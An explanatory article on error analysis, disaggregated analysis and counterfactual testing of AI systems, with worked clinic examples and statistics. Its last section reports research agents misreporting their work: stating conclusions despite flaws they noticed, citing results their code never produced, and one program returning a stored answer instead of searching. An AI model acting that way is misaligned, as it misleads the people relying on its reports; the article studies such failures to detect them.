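# Error analysis, disaggregated analysis and counterfactual testing of AI systems

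## What the three methods are and what an average score hides

Error analysis, disaggregated analysis and counterfactual testing are behavioural methods for studying an artificial intelligence (AI) system, meaning that they require only its inputs and outputs, not access to its internal workings. Error analysis means reading the system's wrong outputs and sorting them into recurring kinds. Disaggregated analysis means measuring performance separately for different groups of people or kinds of input. Counterfactual testing means changing one thing in an input and observing what happens to the output. Researchers have applied these methods to face-analysis software, machine translation and, more recently, large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

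Evaluators usually test an AI system on a fixed set of questions and report one average score. The three methods recover information that is lost in the average.

### Test sets, error rates and benchmarks

A test set is a collection of inputs for which the evaluator already has the right answers. Developers keep these items out of the training data, since a system could otherwise score well by memorising them. The error rate is the share of items the system gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right.

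A hypothetical clinic uses software to sort patients' messages by urgency. Clinicians have labelled 1,000 past messages, and the software gives 900 of them the same label, so its accuracy is 90% and its error rate is 10%. Fluent writers of the clinic's language sent 800 of the messages, and people writing in a second language sent the other 200. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes actual language models that rank patients' messages by urgency. It warns that such models may over- or under-triage certain subpopulations, and says this should be investigated before deployment.

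In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that a research community takes to represent some task or ability and uses as a shared basis for comparing methods. The metric condenses many individual successes and failures into one score. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems. Its metric is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, and researchers treat this score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

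### What one average conceals

An average score constrains the error rate of a small group much less than that of a large one. At the clinic, the 200 second-language messages could contain none of the 100 errors or all of them, so that group's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50% with the same overall score of 90%. Fluent writers sent 800 messages, so their error rate could only be between 0 and 12.5%.

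Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the assumptions that evaluators make without stating them. If the clinic's software files a message about chest pain as routine, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as if it had marked a repeat prescription as urgent.

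A tolerable average score can hide a frequent kind of error. *BoardSafety* (2026) tested six language models on whether operations on electronic development boards were safe. In some scenarios, the right response was that there was not enough information to tell. Gemma-3-12B had an overall accuracy of 69% but recognised only 8 of these 41 scenarios, and no other model did better on them. They made up under 14% of the benchmark, so a model that missed every one could still have scored 86%. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, point out that a single accuracy score also combines whether a response reached a gradable answer with whether that answer was correct. A model may fail to reach an answer because it runs out of its allotted length. A higher length limit may fix that, but it will not fix a wrong answer.

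An average score can hide groups that a model serves badly. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that all the models tested did worse to some degree for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined which features of the writing matter. The study used a language model to translate real Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 models. A one-point rise in a single aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality, on a five-point scale. That is a small difference, but even a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of only about 0.21 points. The prompts were synthetic, and the language model that graded the responses agreed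 only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

Even the record for a single question can mislead, because a benchmark normally asks each question in one wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models on equivalent rewordings of the same questions. Among 164 pairs of models with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model was less dependable in 40, meaning that the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording was smaller. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those 40. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the recorded result for about 11% of questions (the median across models) was the opposite of what the model did on most rewordings. Faghih and colleagues note that someone doing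 an error analysis of such questions may be explaining a failure that a slightly different wording would have removed.

### What each method asks

Error analysis produces a list of a system's failure modes, which are recurring kinds of failure. Some of the work is mechanical, such as tabulating which labels the system confuses, but the rest requires someone to read the failed cases. Raji and colleagues give the example of a system that judges the sentiment of a text. A reader might notice that many of its failures involve sarcasm, which nobody had labelled in the data and which the system may not represent at all.

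Disaggregated analysis identifies the people or inputs for which a system does badly. The analyst divides the test set into slices, subsets whose members share some property, and computes the score for each. The best-known case is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit which found that commercial face-analysis systems were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Slices can also be based on the situation. Hutchinson and colleagues, for example, distinguish between a vision system missing a pedestrian on the pavement and missing one who is crossing the road.

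Counterfactual testing shows which changes in the input alter the output. The investigator builds a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, and compares the outputs. At the clinic this could mean submitting the same message twice with a different patient's name at the bottom. A gap between slices may exist only because the two groups of patients write about different complaints. A counterfactual pair rules out that explanation by keeping the complaint the same, which is why people use these tests when they suspect bias.

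### The case against general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues grouped the three methods under the heading "system output analysis", or "behavioural testing", in a position paper criticising benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities. Their two main targets were ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks. GLUE's creators had started from some 30 proposals by colleagues and filtered them partly on practical grounds such as licensing. About 45% of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite collection of this kind can represent "vision" or "language understanding" in general, and that adding more data would not fix this.

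For anyone interested in a system's broad behaviour, the paper recommends other kinds of evaluation, including system output analysis, which it says can reveal a system's failure modes "and potentially their causes". The claim about causes is much more ambitious, and the paper offers no experiment to support it. That claim rests mainly on counterfactual testing, which the paper says can give insight into causal mechanisms, where disaggregated analysis shows only the disparity. The reasoning is partly sound. If two messages differ only in a name, and the label changes reliably with the name, then the name caused the change. The pair alone does not show why the system responds to names, or whether the fault lies in its training data or somewhere else.

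Ablation, another of their recommendations, investigates causes by changing the system, whereas a counterfactual test changes only the input. The experimenter removes components of the system one at a time, or withholds part of the training data, and measures how the modified system performs. Research on a model's internals, usually called interpretability, examines the numerical values inside the model while it processes an input. Ablation and interpretability research normally require access that only the developer has, or a model whose parameters are public. An outsider can run the behavioural methods on a commercial product but sees only its outputs, which may be unrepresentative. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, cautions that a model's behaviour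 may change when something in the input suggests a test.

Detailed findings about failures do not produce a neat ranking of systems from best to worst. Raji and colleagues called this "a feature, in our view, and not a bug", because they wanted evaluation to resemble land surveying, where the aim is to learn the shape of the terrain. A clinic that must choose between two products can still compare them, but only point by point. One product may miss fewer urgent messages while the other works better for second-language writers, and somebody must decide which matters more. Anyone who chooses by the average score also makes that decision, by giving every error the same weight.

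People who don't object to benchmarks have since supported the proposal. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and recommended an analysis of common failure modes for each new one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read transcripts for failure modes that aggregate metrics may not show, and to categorise them systematically.

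### Telling a finding from chance

Splitting a test set into slices produces many scores, each based on fewer items than the full set, and some will look alarming by chance. Three statistical ideas help to distinguish these from real problems.

A confidence interval expresses how far a measured figure might lie from the true one. The clinic's 1,000 messages are a sample of all the messages that patients might send, and another thousand would have given a slightly different accuracy. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value 95 times in 100. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* items, a common approximation is

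*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, the interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. A slice with the same accuracy but a fifth as many messages would have an interval more than twice as wide.

The right width for an interval also depends on what the figure is supposed to describe. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for the wider universe are larger because they allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark's own questions but not for the wider universe.

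"Significantly" here refers to a significance test. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data if there were no real difference between, say, two groups of writers. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Mandujano Reyes (2026) notes in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that when two models answer the same questions, a difference between them is significant at the 5% level if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A significant gap may still be too small to matter, and the test can miss a real one.

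At the conventional 5% significance threshold, one test in twenty gives a false alarm on average when no difference exists, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of tests. Comparing four models pair by pair takes six tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Mandujano Reyes obtained 19% in a simulation, which is still nearly four times the rate for a single test. The figure is lower because the pairs share models, so their results tend to move together. Disaggregated analysis can easily involve more tests. Someone who checks twenty unrelated slices of data has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" disparity, even if the system performs equally well on all of them.

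Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Many corrections control the family-wise error rate, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) defines as the probability of any false positive across all comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 15 tests a p-value must fall below 0.0033. Holm's method applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it step by step for the others, so it misses fewer real differences. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those the analyst reports, which suits an exploratory search through many slices.

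Such corrections change conclusions. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small, older models on 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 gaps between them looked significant, and 3 remained significant after correction. *evalci* (2026) re-examined a published ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not significant. It corrected for all 36 possible pairs because comparisons that an analyst makes but doesn't report also count.

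Much published work has lacked even the first of these safeguards. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 195 papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that 31 reported statistical significance and 26 gave error bars of any kind. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Correcting for multiple comparisons has a drawback, since a stricter threshold will miss some real disparities, and for a small group of patients that may be a worse mistake than a false alarm. An analyst can miss fewer of them by choosing a few comparisons before looking at the results and correcting only for those, provided that any later finding is reported as a lead to be confirmed on a fresh sample.

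## Error analysis by hand

The clinic's software mislabelled 100 of its 1,000 messages. The first step in analysing those errors is to make a table of which labels the software confused, which doesn't require reading the messages. Suppose the clinic sorts messages as urgent, soon or routine. The table, called a confusion matrix, has one row for each label the clinicians chose and one column for each label the software chose.

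| Clinicians' label | Software: urgent | Software: soon | Software: routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 130 | 15 | 5 |
| Soon | 20 | 240 | 40 |
| Routine | 2 | 18 | 530 |

The 900 correct answers lie on the diagonal and the 100 errors lie off it. The system's most common error, with 40 cases, was filing a "soon" message as routine. It also filed five urgent messages as routine, and a clinic would want to read those first.

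Raji and colleagues trace the technique to a 1955 study of speech perception by George Miller and Patricia Nicely, who tabulated the consonants listeners reported hearing against those speakers had said. Their tables showed which sounds people mistake for one another. A confusion matrix does not show what the confused items have in common, so someone has to read them to find out.

### Turning notes into categories

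*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed procedure for this reading. The procedure is meant for natural language generation (NLG), the branch of AI that produces text, but most of the steps apply to other systems too.

The analyst draws a random sample of failures, or takes all of them if there are only 100. Picking the hardest inputs or the lowest-scored outputs finds errors faster, but the resulting counts are weak evidence of how common each error is in general. The sample should leave out any cases that the developers examined while building the system, since they have probably fixed those.

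The analyst then reads each failure together with its input and writes down what went wrong. At the clinic, one note might be "patient says the tablets have not helped, filed as if they had". After a few dozen notes, some start to look alike, and the analyst groups them into categories. The analyst can also start from a theory of what can go wrong, or adapt an existing error taxonomy (a set of defined categories). Both approaches save time, but real errors may not fit the ready-made categories.

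Each category needs a written definition, with examples and borderline cases. The clinic might define "negation" as any message that denies something with a word such as "not", "no" or "never", and would then have to decide whether "without" counts. Definitions usually need several trial rounds, because those that seem clear to their author often confuse the next person. Once the definitions are stable, the analyst counts the errors in each category and checks the largest categories against the data again, preferably using new messages.

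In practice the work is less orderly. In her University of Edinburgh lecture *Error Analysis, a.k.a. actually looking at our output*, Allaway (2026) described the order in which she did the analyses for one of her own papers, about software that detects whether a text supports or opposes something. She began by reading outputs, noticing types of error, labelling them and scoring the system on each type. That analysis appeared fifth in the published paper. She did the paper's first analysis last, after a reviewer asked for it.

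The reader's expectations can distort the analysis. Someone who expects trouble with negation will notice every "not" and may miss that the same messages mention two medicines. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend writing down expectations in advance, so that others can compare them with the results. They also advise shuffling the items and, when comparing several systems, hiding which system produced each output. Ideally, the errors are sorted by people who did not write the study.

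### Checking the categories with a second reader

A second person should apply the same definitions without seeing the first person's answers. Suppose two people at the clinic sort the 100 errors by whether they involve negation. Both say yes to 40 and no to 45, so they agree on 85. Only the first says yes to another 10, and only the second says yes to the remaining 5.

Some of that agreement would arise even if both were guessing. The first person says yes to 50% of the errors and the second to 45%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the time and both say no 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the time, so they would agree on 50%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the observed agreement *p*ₒ exceeds the chance agreement *p*ₑ, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

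κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give 0.8 as an example threshold for reliable guidelines, though for Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic. By that standard the clinic's definition needs more work. A confusion matrix of one person's categories against the other's would show where they disagree. Perhaps only the first person counted "without" as negation. After discussing the 15 disputed cases, the two agree that 50 errors involve negation.

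Kappa can be low for a rare category even when readers seldom disagree. If both readers found sarcasm in the same 2 errors and each found it in 3 more that the other did not, they would agree on 94 of the 100 errors, but kappa would be only 0.37. For such a category, it makes more sense to look at the disputed cases than at kappa.

Some researchers object to aiming for high agreement. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues report in *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* the criticism that this goal assumes the material has a single objective reading, and that a strict set of categories can exclude real insights. The objection is strongest early on, while the analyst is still discovering what kinds of error exist, but anyone who then publishes a count needs other people to be able to reproduce it.

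### Comparing failures with successes

Half of the clinic's errors involve negation, but this is evidence of a weakness only if negation is less common in the correctly sorted messages. If half of all messages contained a negation, about half of the errors would too, even if negation had no effect on the software.

Of the 1,000 messages, 200 contain a negation. The software got 50 of those wrong, an error rate of 25% (approximate 95% confidence interval 19 to 31%). It also got 50 of the other 800 wrong, an error rate of 6.25% (4.6 to 7.9%). The two intervals are far apart. The software is therefore four times as likely to fail on a message with a negation, which reading the failures alone could not have shown.

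The analyst does not need to read all 900 successes. A random sample of 100 would contain about 17 messages with a negation, compared with 50 among the 100 failures, which is enough to show the difference. The comparison requires a category that can also apply to successes, such as "contains a negation", rather than one that presupposes an error, such as "misread the negation". Error rates also differ between fluent and second-language writers, which requires a separate comparison.

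### Negation in machine translation

*It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) had found a similar weakness in real machine translation systems. It tested 17 translation directions, each from one language into another. Negation in a sentence could significantly lower the quality of its translation, in some cases by more than 60%.

Such mistakes barely affected scores on standard metrics. The best known metric, BLEU, counts how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference translation, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. If no words repeat, an otherwise perfect translation that drops the word "not" from the middle of a 20-word sentence scores about 0.86 out of 1. A translation that keeps the "not" but replaces one word in the middle with a harmless synonym gets about the same score. Someone has to read the two translations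 to see that only the first reverses the meaning of the sentence.

BLEU has nonetheless remained the usual metric. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) found that it was the most common metric in the 2023 papers examined, although two new metrics for negation were introduced that year. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found BLEU in 81.5% of the machine translation papers in its sample from 2020 to 2025.

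Translation systems have improved. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the main clause of each translation was affirmative or negated, because the usual metrics are unreliable for this. Current models preserved negation accurately, though slightly less often than they preserved affirmative statements.

Language models still make errors with negation on other tasks. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71% of the answers were the same as for the question without "not" (here, Madrid). An error taxonomy therefore goes out of date, and a category of error that has nearly vanished from one task may persist in another.

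### Failures that are not failures

An output counts as an error when it differs from the reference answer, but sometimes the reference or the scoring is wrong. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a language model to recommend repairs from the text of vehicle-warranty claims. A second language model scored each recommendation from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the repair a technician had recorded. Of 1,500 recommendations, 81 scored below 0.8, and the researchers checked those by hand.

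In 19 of the 81, the recommendation meant the same as the technician's record. For example, one record explained at length why a tyre needed replacing, and the model wrote "replace tire". Another 16 described the right repair in more or less detail than the record did, such as "sunroof assembly" where the technician had named the track and shade of a panoramic roof. Mo and colleagues regard these as meaningful deviations because the level of detail affects estimates of labour and parts. The other 46 were plain errors. The model named the wrong part in 23 cases, left out a repair in 17, and chose the wrong action for the right part in 6, such as replacing a timing cover that only needed resealing.

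So about a quarter of the low scores were false alarms, or more than two fifths if the differences in detail also count as false alarms. The scoring model probably also gave some failures high scores. When people scored the system's output for 200 claims on the same scale, they put 18.5% below 0.8, while the scoring model put only 5.4% of the 1,500 below 0.8. An analyst who reads only the low-scored outputs will miss failures that scored well, which is another reason to read some apparent successes.

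Faulty records also affected the results. When the researchers kept only claims with clear and consistent records, the system's accuracy, as judged by people, rose from 81.5% to 92.0%. Some of that rise may have come from dropping claims that were hard for anyone to interpret. A system can also produce errors by accurately repeating bad input. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a footballer who scores three goals in a match but is credited with only one in the data, so even a perfect program would write a false match report.

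Analysts often set such cases aside. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, for instance, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) had annotators ignore any item whose reference answer appeared to be wrong. This keeps the other categories clean, but a separate category for wrong references would do the same and also record how many there are. Correcting references only among the failures introduces a bias, because it can raise the score but never lower it. If the clinic discovers that its clinicians mislabelled 10 of the 100 "errors", the software's accuracy rises to 91%. But there may be just as many messages among the 900 unchecked successes that the clinicians and the software both got wrong.

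### Why a category is not yet a cause

The clinic now knows that its software fails more often on messages with a negation, but not why. The software may be overlooking the word "not", or the difficulty may be that these messages are longer or mention more symptoms.

Sometimes even the description of an error is disputable. Van Miltenburg and colleagues imagine a sports summary which says that player A scored 2 points, when A scored 1 and B scored 2. The error could be a wrong number or a wrong name, since correcting either would make the sentence true. A rule such as "when in doubt, call it a name error" helps people sort these cases consistently, but it doesn't show which mistake the system made, and that may be impossible to know from the output. For the same reason, van Miltenburg and colleagues are wary of labels such as "hallucination" and "omission", which describe a process inside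 the system that the reader has not observed.

An error category can be accurate and still suggest the wrong cause. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were almost always right on affirmative prompts, and all were significantly worse on negated ones. Measurements inside the models showed that they did respond to the negation, but the response often failed to carry through to the final answer. Someone reading only the outputs could correctly label these failures "negation errors" but would wrongly guess that the models were ignoring the negation.

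A good error category suggests what to test next. Van Miltenburg and colleagues propose building a new test set around the suspected property, which can later be used to check whether a repair has worked. The clinic could collect several hundred new messages that contain a negation and match them with messages of similar length and complaint that don't. If the gap in error rates disappeared, length or complaint would be the more likely cause.

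### How seldom researchers publish error analyses

Van Miltenburg and colleagues set out to compile a general taxonomy of errors in machine-written text from published papers, but gave up because so few papers described any errors. At three conferences on text generation, they counted the papers that presented a system and could therefore have included an error analysis. None of the 16 papers from 2010 included one, compared with 1 of 20 in 2015 and 4 of 35 in 2020. More than half of these papers did not mention any errors in the system's output.

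A later count, in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), was somewhat higher. Of 66 papers from 2021, 15 (23%) analysed errors or at least demonstrated failures. A few examples were enough to qualify, so the increase does not show that practice had improved.

Researchers do not seem to doubt the value of error analysis. In the follow-up survey by van Miltenburg and colleagues, which drew 72 responses, nobody who had read an error analysis called it useless. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and recognition from reviewers, and 26 of the 32 people who answered the question said more time would make them more likely to do an error analysis. Of 30 respondents, 17 found the task enjoyable, 17 found it tedious, and nine found it both. The respondents had chosen to answer a survey about error analysis, so they were probably keener on it than most of their colleagues.

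Yang and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers with any human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% to 46%. Most of these judges produce scores, which don't replace reading the failures, though some researchers have begun to use language models for that too.

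## Error analysis carried out by language models

One person can read the clinic's 100 misfiled messages in an afternoon. Records of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as web search and code, take far longer to read. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out scientific research projects and collected 800 transcripts, averaging 92 steps each. A reader also has to open the files the agent left behind, since an agent's report may include a result that its code never produced. Reviewing all 800 by hand was impractical, so experts labelled 50 and a language model labelled the rest.

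Short answers are also a problem when there are many of them. Dozens of models tested on the same few dozen benchmarks can easily produce tens of thousands of wrong answers.

### How ErrorMap sorts failures

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduced ErrorMap, a method that works in much the same order as a human analyst, first writing notes on single failures and then creating categories. For each failure, a language model acting as the judge receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The correct answers are most useful when the reference is only a letter or a number, because they show the working.

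The judge lists what a right answer needs. For each item, it records whether and how well the wrong answer covers it, with a quotation as evidence. It then identifies the first major error, summarises it in a few sentences and gives it a short label.

One problem was to find all positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001. The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer, and the judge labelled the error "Incomplete solution set". The judge also noted in its checklist that the model had stopped its search early. The model never tried 9 as the largest number, but this didn't affect the result because no solution has 9 as its largest number. Picking the "first major error" therefore takes some judgement about which flaws mattered.

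Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first error because it usually carries over into later steps. But people often disagree about where a failure begins. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators independently marked the step where teams of agents went wrong, and their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64). *AgentRx* (2026) uses a narrower definition, the earliest failure that the agent does not recover from.

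ErrorMap's second stage uses only the labels, so it won't correct any failure that the judge mislabelled in the first stage. The model reads up to 500 labels at a time, along with how often each occurs, and proposes at most 25 categories with short definitions. It revises the list as more batches arrive, reviews the result, and assigns each label to exactly one category. Repeating this process within a category produces subcategories.

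### What ErrorAtlas contains

ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built by running ErrorMap on the results of 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures, roughly 7,000 in all, and the analysis took about three hours. It produced 17 categories, of which these were the most common:

| Category | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
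| Missing required element | The answer left out something the task asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | The model misunderstood the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | An inference did not follow | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | The model mistook one thing for another | 9.0% |
| Computation error | A calculation or derivation was wrong | 8.5% |

An accurate answer can still fall into the first category. When a user asked what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but did not list the inactive ingredients. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to such omissions. The models they name, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The percentages are also shares of the failures, so they do not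 show how often a model fails on a given kind of task.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, were only weakly related to reasoning. If so, a low score on these benchmarks partly reflects arithmetic slips, missing parts and miscounting.

But half of that 44% consists of computation errors, a category whose definition includes "faulty derivations". In one of the paper's examples, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It used a formula that applies only when the planes are in general position, which these were not, and got 166 instead of 48. Most people would call that a reasoning error. If all the computation errors counted as reasoning errors, the figure would fall to about 22%. The true share is probably somewhere between 22% and 44%, and finding it would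 require rereading the computation errors.

### Testing the judge

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the taxonomy covers 95.2% of the failures, but this does not show that the errors are in the right categories. High coverage is easy to achieve with categories as broad as "logical reasoning error".

The ErrorMap paper reports an accuracy of 92% for the labels it assigns to failures. A second language model saw a failure with two labels, the one ErrorMap had assigned and another drawn at random from the taxonomy, and chose the better fit. Guessing would score 50%. The test is lenient because the random label is usually clearly wrong. Suppose ErrorMap had put every failure in a category that was nearly right, such as "incomplete reasoning" for an error of logic. The correct category would be the alternative in only one of 16 trials on average. In the other 15, the second model would prefer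 the nearly right label, so the accuracy would be about 94% even though every assignment was wrong.

In a more revealing check, the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, ran the first stage again, and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 30 pairs the labels differed only in how specific they were, in 45 they partly overlapped, and in 25 they named different errors. Some failures have more than one fair description, but a quarter is a lot if someone wants to rely on the label of a particular case.

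The broad categories were more stable than the individual labels. With reworded instructions and a 50% larger sample, the process recovered 88% of the original categories. A smaller model working from half the original sample recovered only about half of the original categories, though these included eight of the ten most common.

MMLU-Pro allows a comparison with human work because its creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand. They attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question, with 10% left over. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorMap's five categories had a similar distribution, although two of them corresponded to a single manual category and there was no "other" category. This is encouraging, but similar totals can hide disagreement about individual cases. Two readers at the clinic could each count 50 negation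 errors among the 100 messages without picking any of the same ones.

A better test has people label the same errors without seeing the model's answers. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRAGREST*, a study of how well language models grasp implied meanings. GPT-4.1-mini had sorted the errors into five kinds, such as taking a remark too literally, and three people then labelled 40 of the errors. The people agreed with one another 83.8% of the time (kappa 0.63) and with the model 82.6% of the time (kappa 0.61), so on this small sample the model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. Both kappas are below the 0.8 that van Miltenburg and colleagues offered as an example threshold, which suggests that the definitions were loose. GPT-4.1-mini had also devised the categories, so the test could not show whether people would have devised different ones.

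### Searching for failures that no benchmark contains

ErrorMap can only sort failures that existing tests have produced. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, *PROBELLM*, 2026) also writes new questions. It starts from benchmark questions that the target model got wrong and has another language model generate more. Some are small variations on an earlier question, which show whether a failure recurs. Others cover topics that the search has not yet reached. The question-writing model can run code and search the web to establish the right answer.

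A method called Monte Carlo tree search decides where to look next. Each question is a node in a tree, and the questions generated from it are its branches. The search gives each candidate question *v* the score

*f*/*n* + β √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of new questions that have grown out of *v*, *f* is how many of those the target got wrong, and *N* is the same count as *n* for the question above *v* in the tree. The first term favours questions whose offspring often cause failures. The second favours neglected questions, and the constant β sets how much weight they get.

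ProbeLLM then groups the failures. It describes each error in words and places failures close together if both the questions and the errors are similar. Grouping failures by question alone would tend to sort them by topic, such as chemistry or law, rather than by how the target failed. A clustering algorithm finds the dense groups. For each group, a language model writes a description of the failure mode from a few typical failures and several from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. Like the clinic's comparison of failures with successes, these pairs help to show where the weakness stops.

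Huang and colleagues ran 100 steps of the search on each of five benchmarks for 12 models. The models failed between 31 and 90% of the new questions, depending on the model and benchmark. The search seeks out trouble, so these figures say nothing about how often a model fails in ordinary use. For the four models with a direct comparison, ProbeLLM found more groups than clustering the failures on existing benchmarks did:

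| Target model | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

Human checks suggest that the groups are meaningful. Given four failures from one group and a fifth from another, people identified the odd one out 93% of the time. However, for the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the failures belonged to no group. The number of groups also depends on the source of the questions. GPT-5.2 had 5 groups in a comparison of successive models, but 10 when either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions.

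Wrong answer keys can also inflate the number of recorded failures. Human reviewers accepted the reference answer for 93.6% of the questions they checked, and GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its questions. If 6.4% of the keys were wrong and each caused a good answer to be recorded as a failure, they would account for about a fifth of GPT-5.2's failures. If the rate of wrong keys stays fixed, that share grows as models improve.

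The descriptions can also mix observed errors with guesses about their causes. One group concerned database design. When asked for a library catalogue that stores each fact only once, the target model created a separate table for authors but kept an author column in the table of books. This error is visible in the output, but ProbeLLM's description also suggests that the model was matching common templates without checking them, which is a guess about what happened inside it.

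### Failures of agents

Fei and colleagues built their taxonomy of research agents' failures by hand before giving the work to a model. Experts read complete transcripts along with the code, data and reports, and revised their categories until further reading turned up nothing new. The final taxonomy has 45 failure patterns under four headings: claims that don't match the evidence, shallow reasoning and failure to change course, dubious shortcuts and overclaiming, and engineering faults.

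Three experts then labelled 50 transcripts independently. They revised the definitions over five rounds and reached a kappa of 0.85, which is high for so many categories. Newcomers to a taxonomy, who have not spent five rounds settling their differences, may agree less. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy, sorts 1,642 transcripts of multi-agent systems into 14 failure modes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Repair or Resample?* (2026) took four categories from MAST, and three annotators who had practised on examples reached a kappa of 0.62 when choosing the main category for each failure.

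Fei and colleagues compared two model judges with their experts. One read only the transcript, in a single pass, and its agreement with the experts reached a kappa of 0.53. The other could open every file and run code, and it reached 0.75. It also had a detailed rubric and had to cite evidence for each finding, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. But some failures are nearly impossible to catch without that access. For example, one agent was asked to search for a good error-correction scheme for quantum computers. Its program contained a real search, but the search was turned off by default and the program returned a stored answer instead.

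The better judge found 12,712 failures in the 800 transcripts, about 16 in each. In 82.5% of the transcripts, the agent identified a serious problem with its own work but still reported its original conclusion. These counts are approximate, because the judge missed about a fifth of the failures marked in the 50 expert-labelled transcripts. In *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents working together, people agreed with a model's labels on 48 of 50 transcripts. *MAESTRO* (2026), however, found that model judges given the same inputs and definitions could still disagree about the kind of failure.

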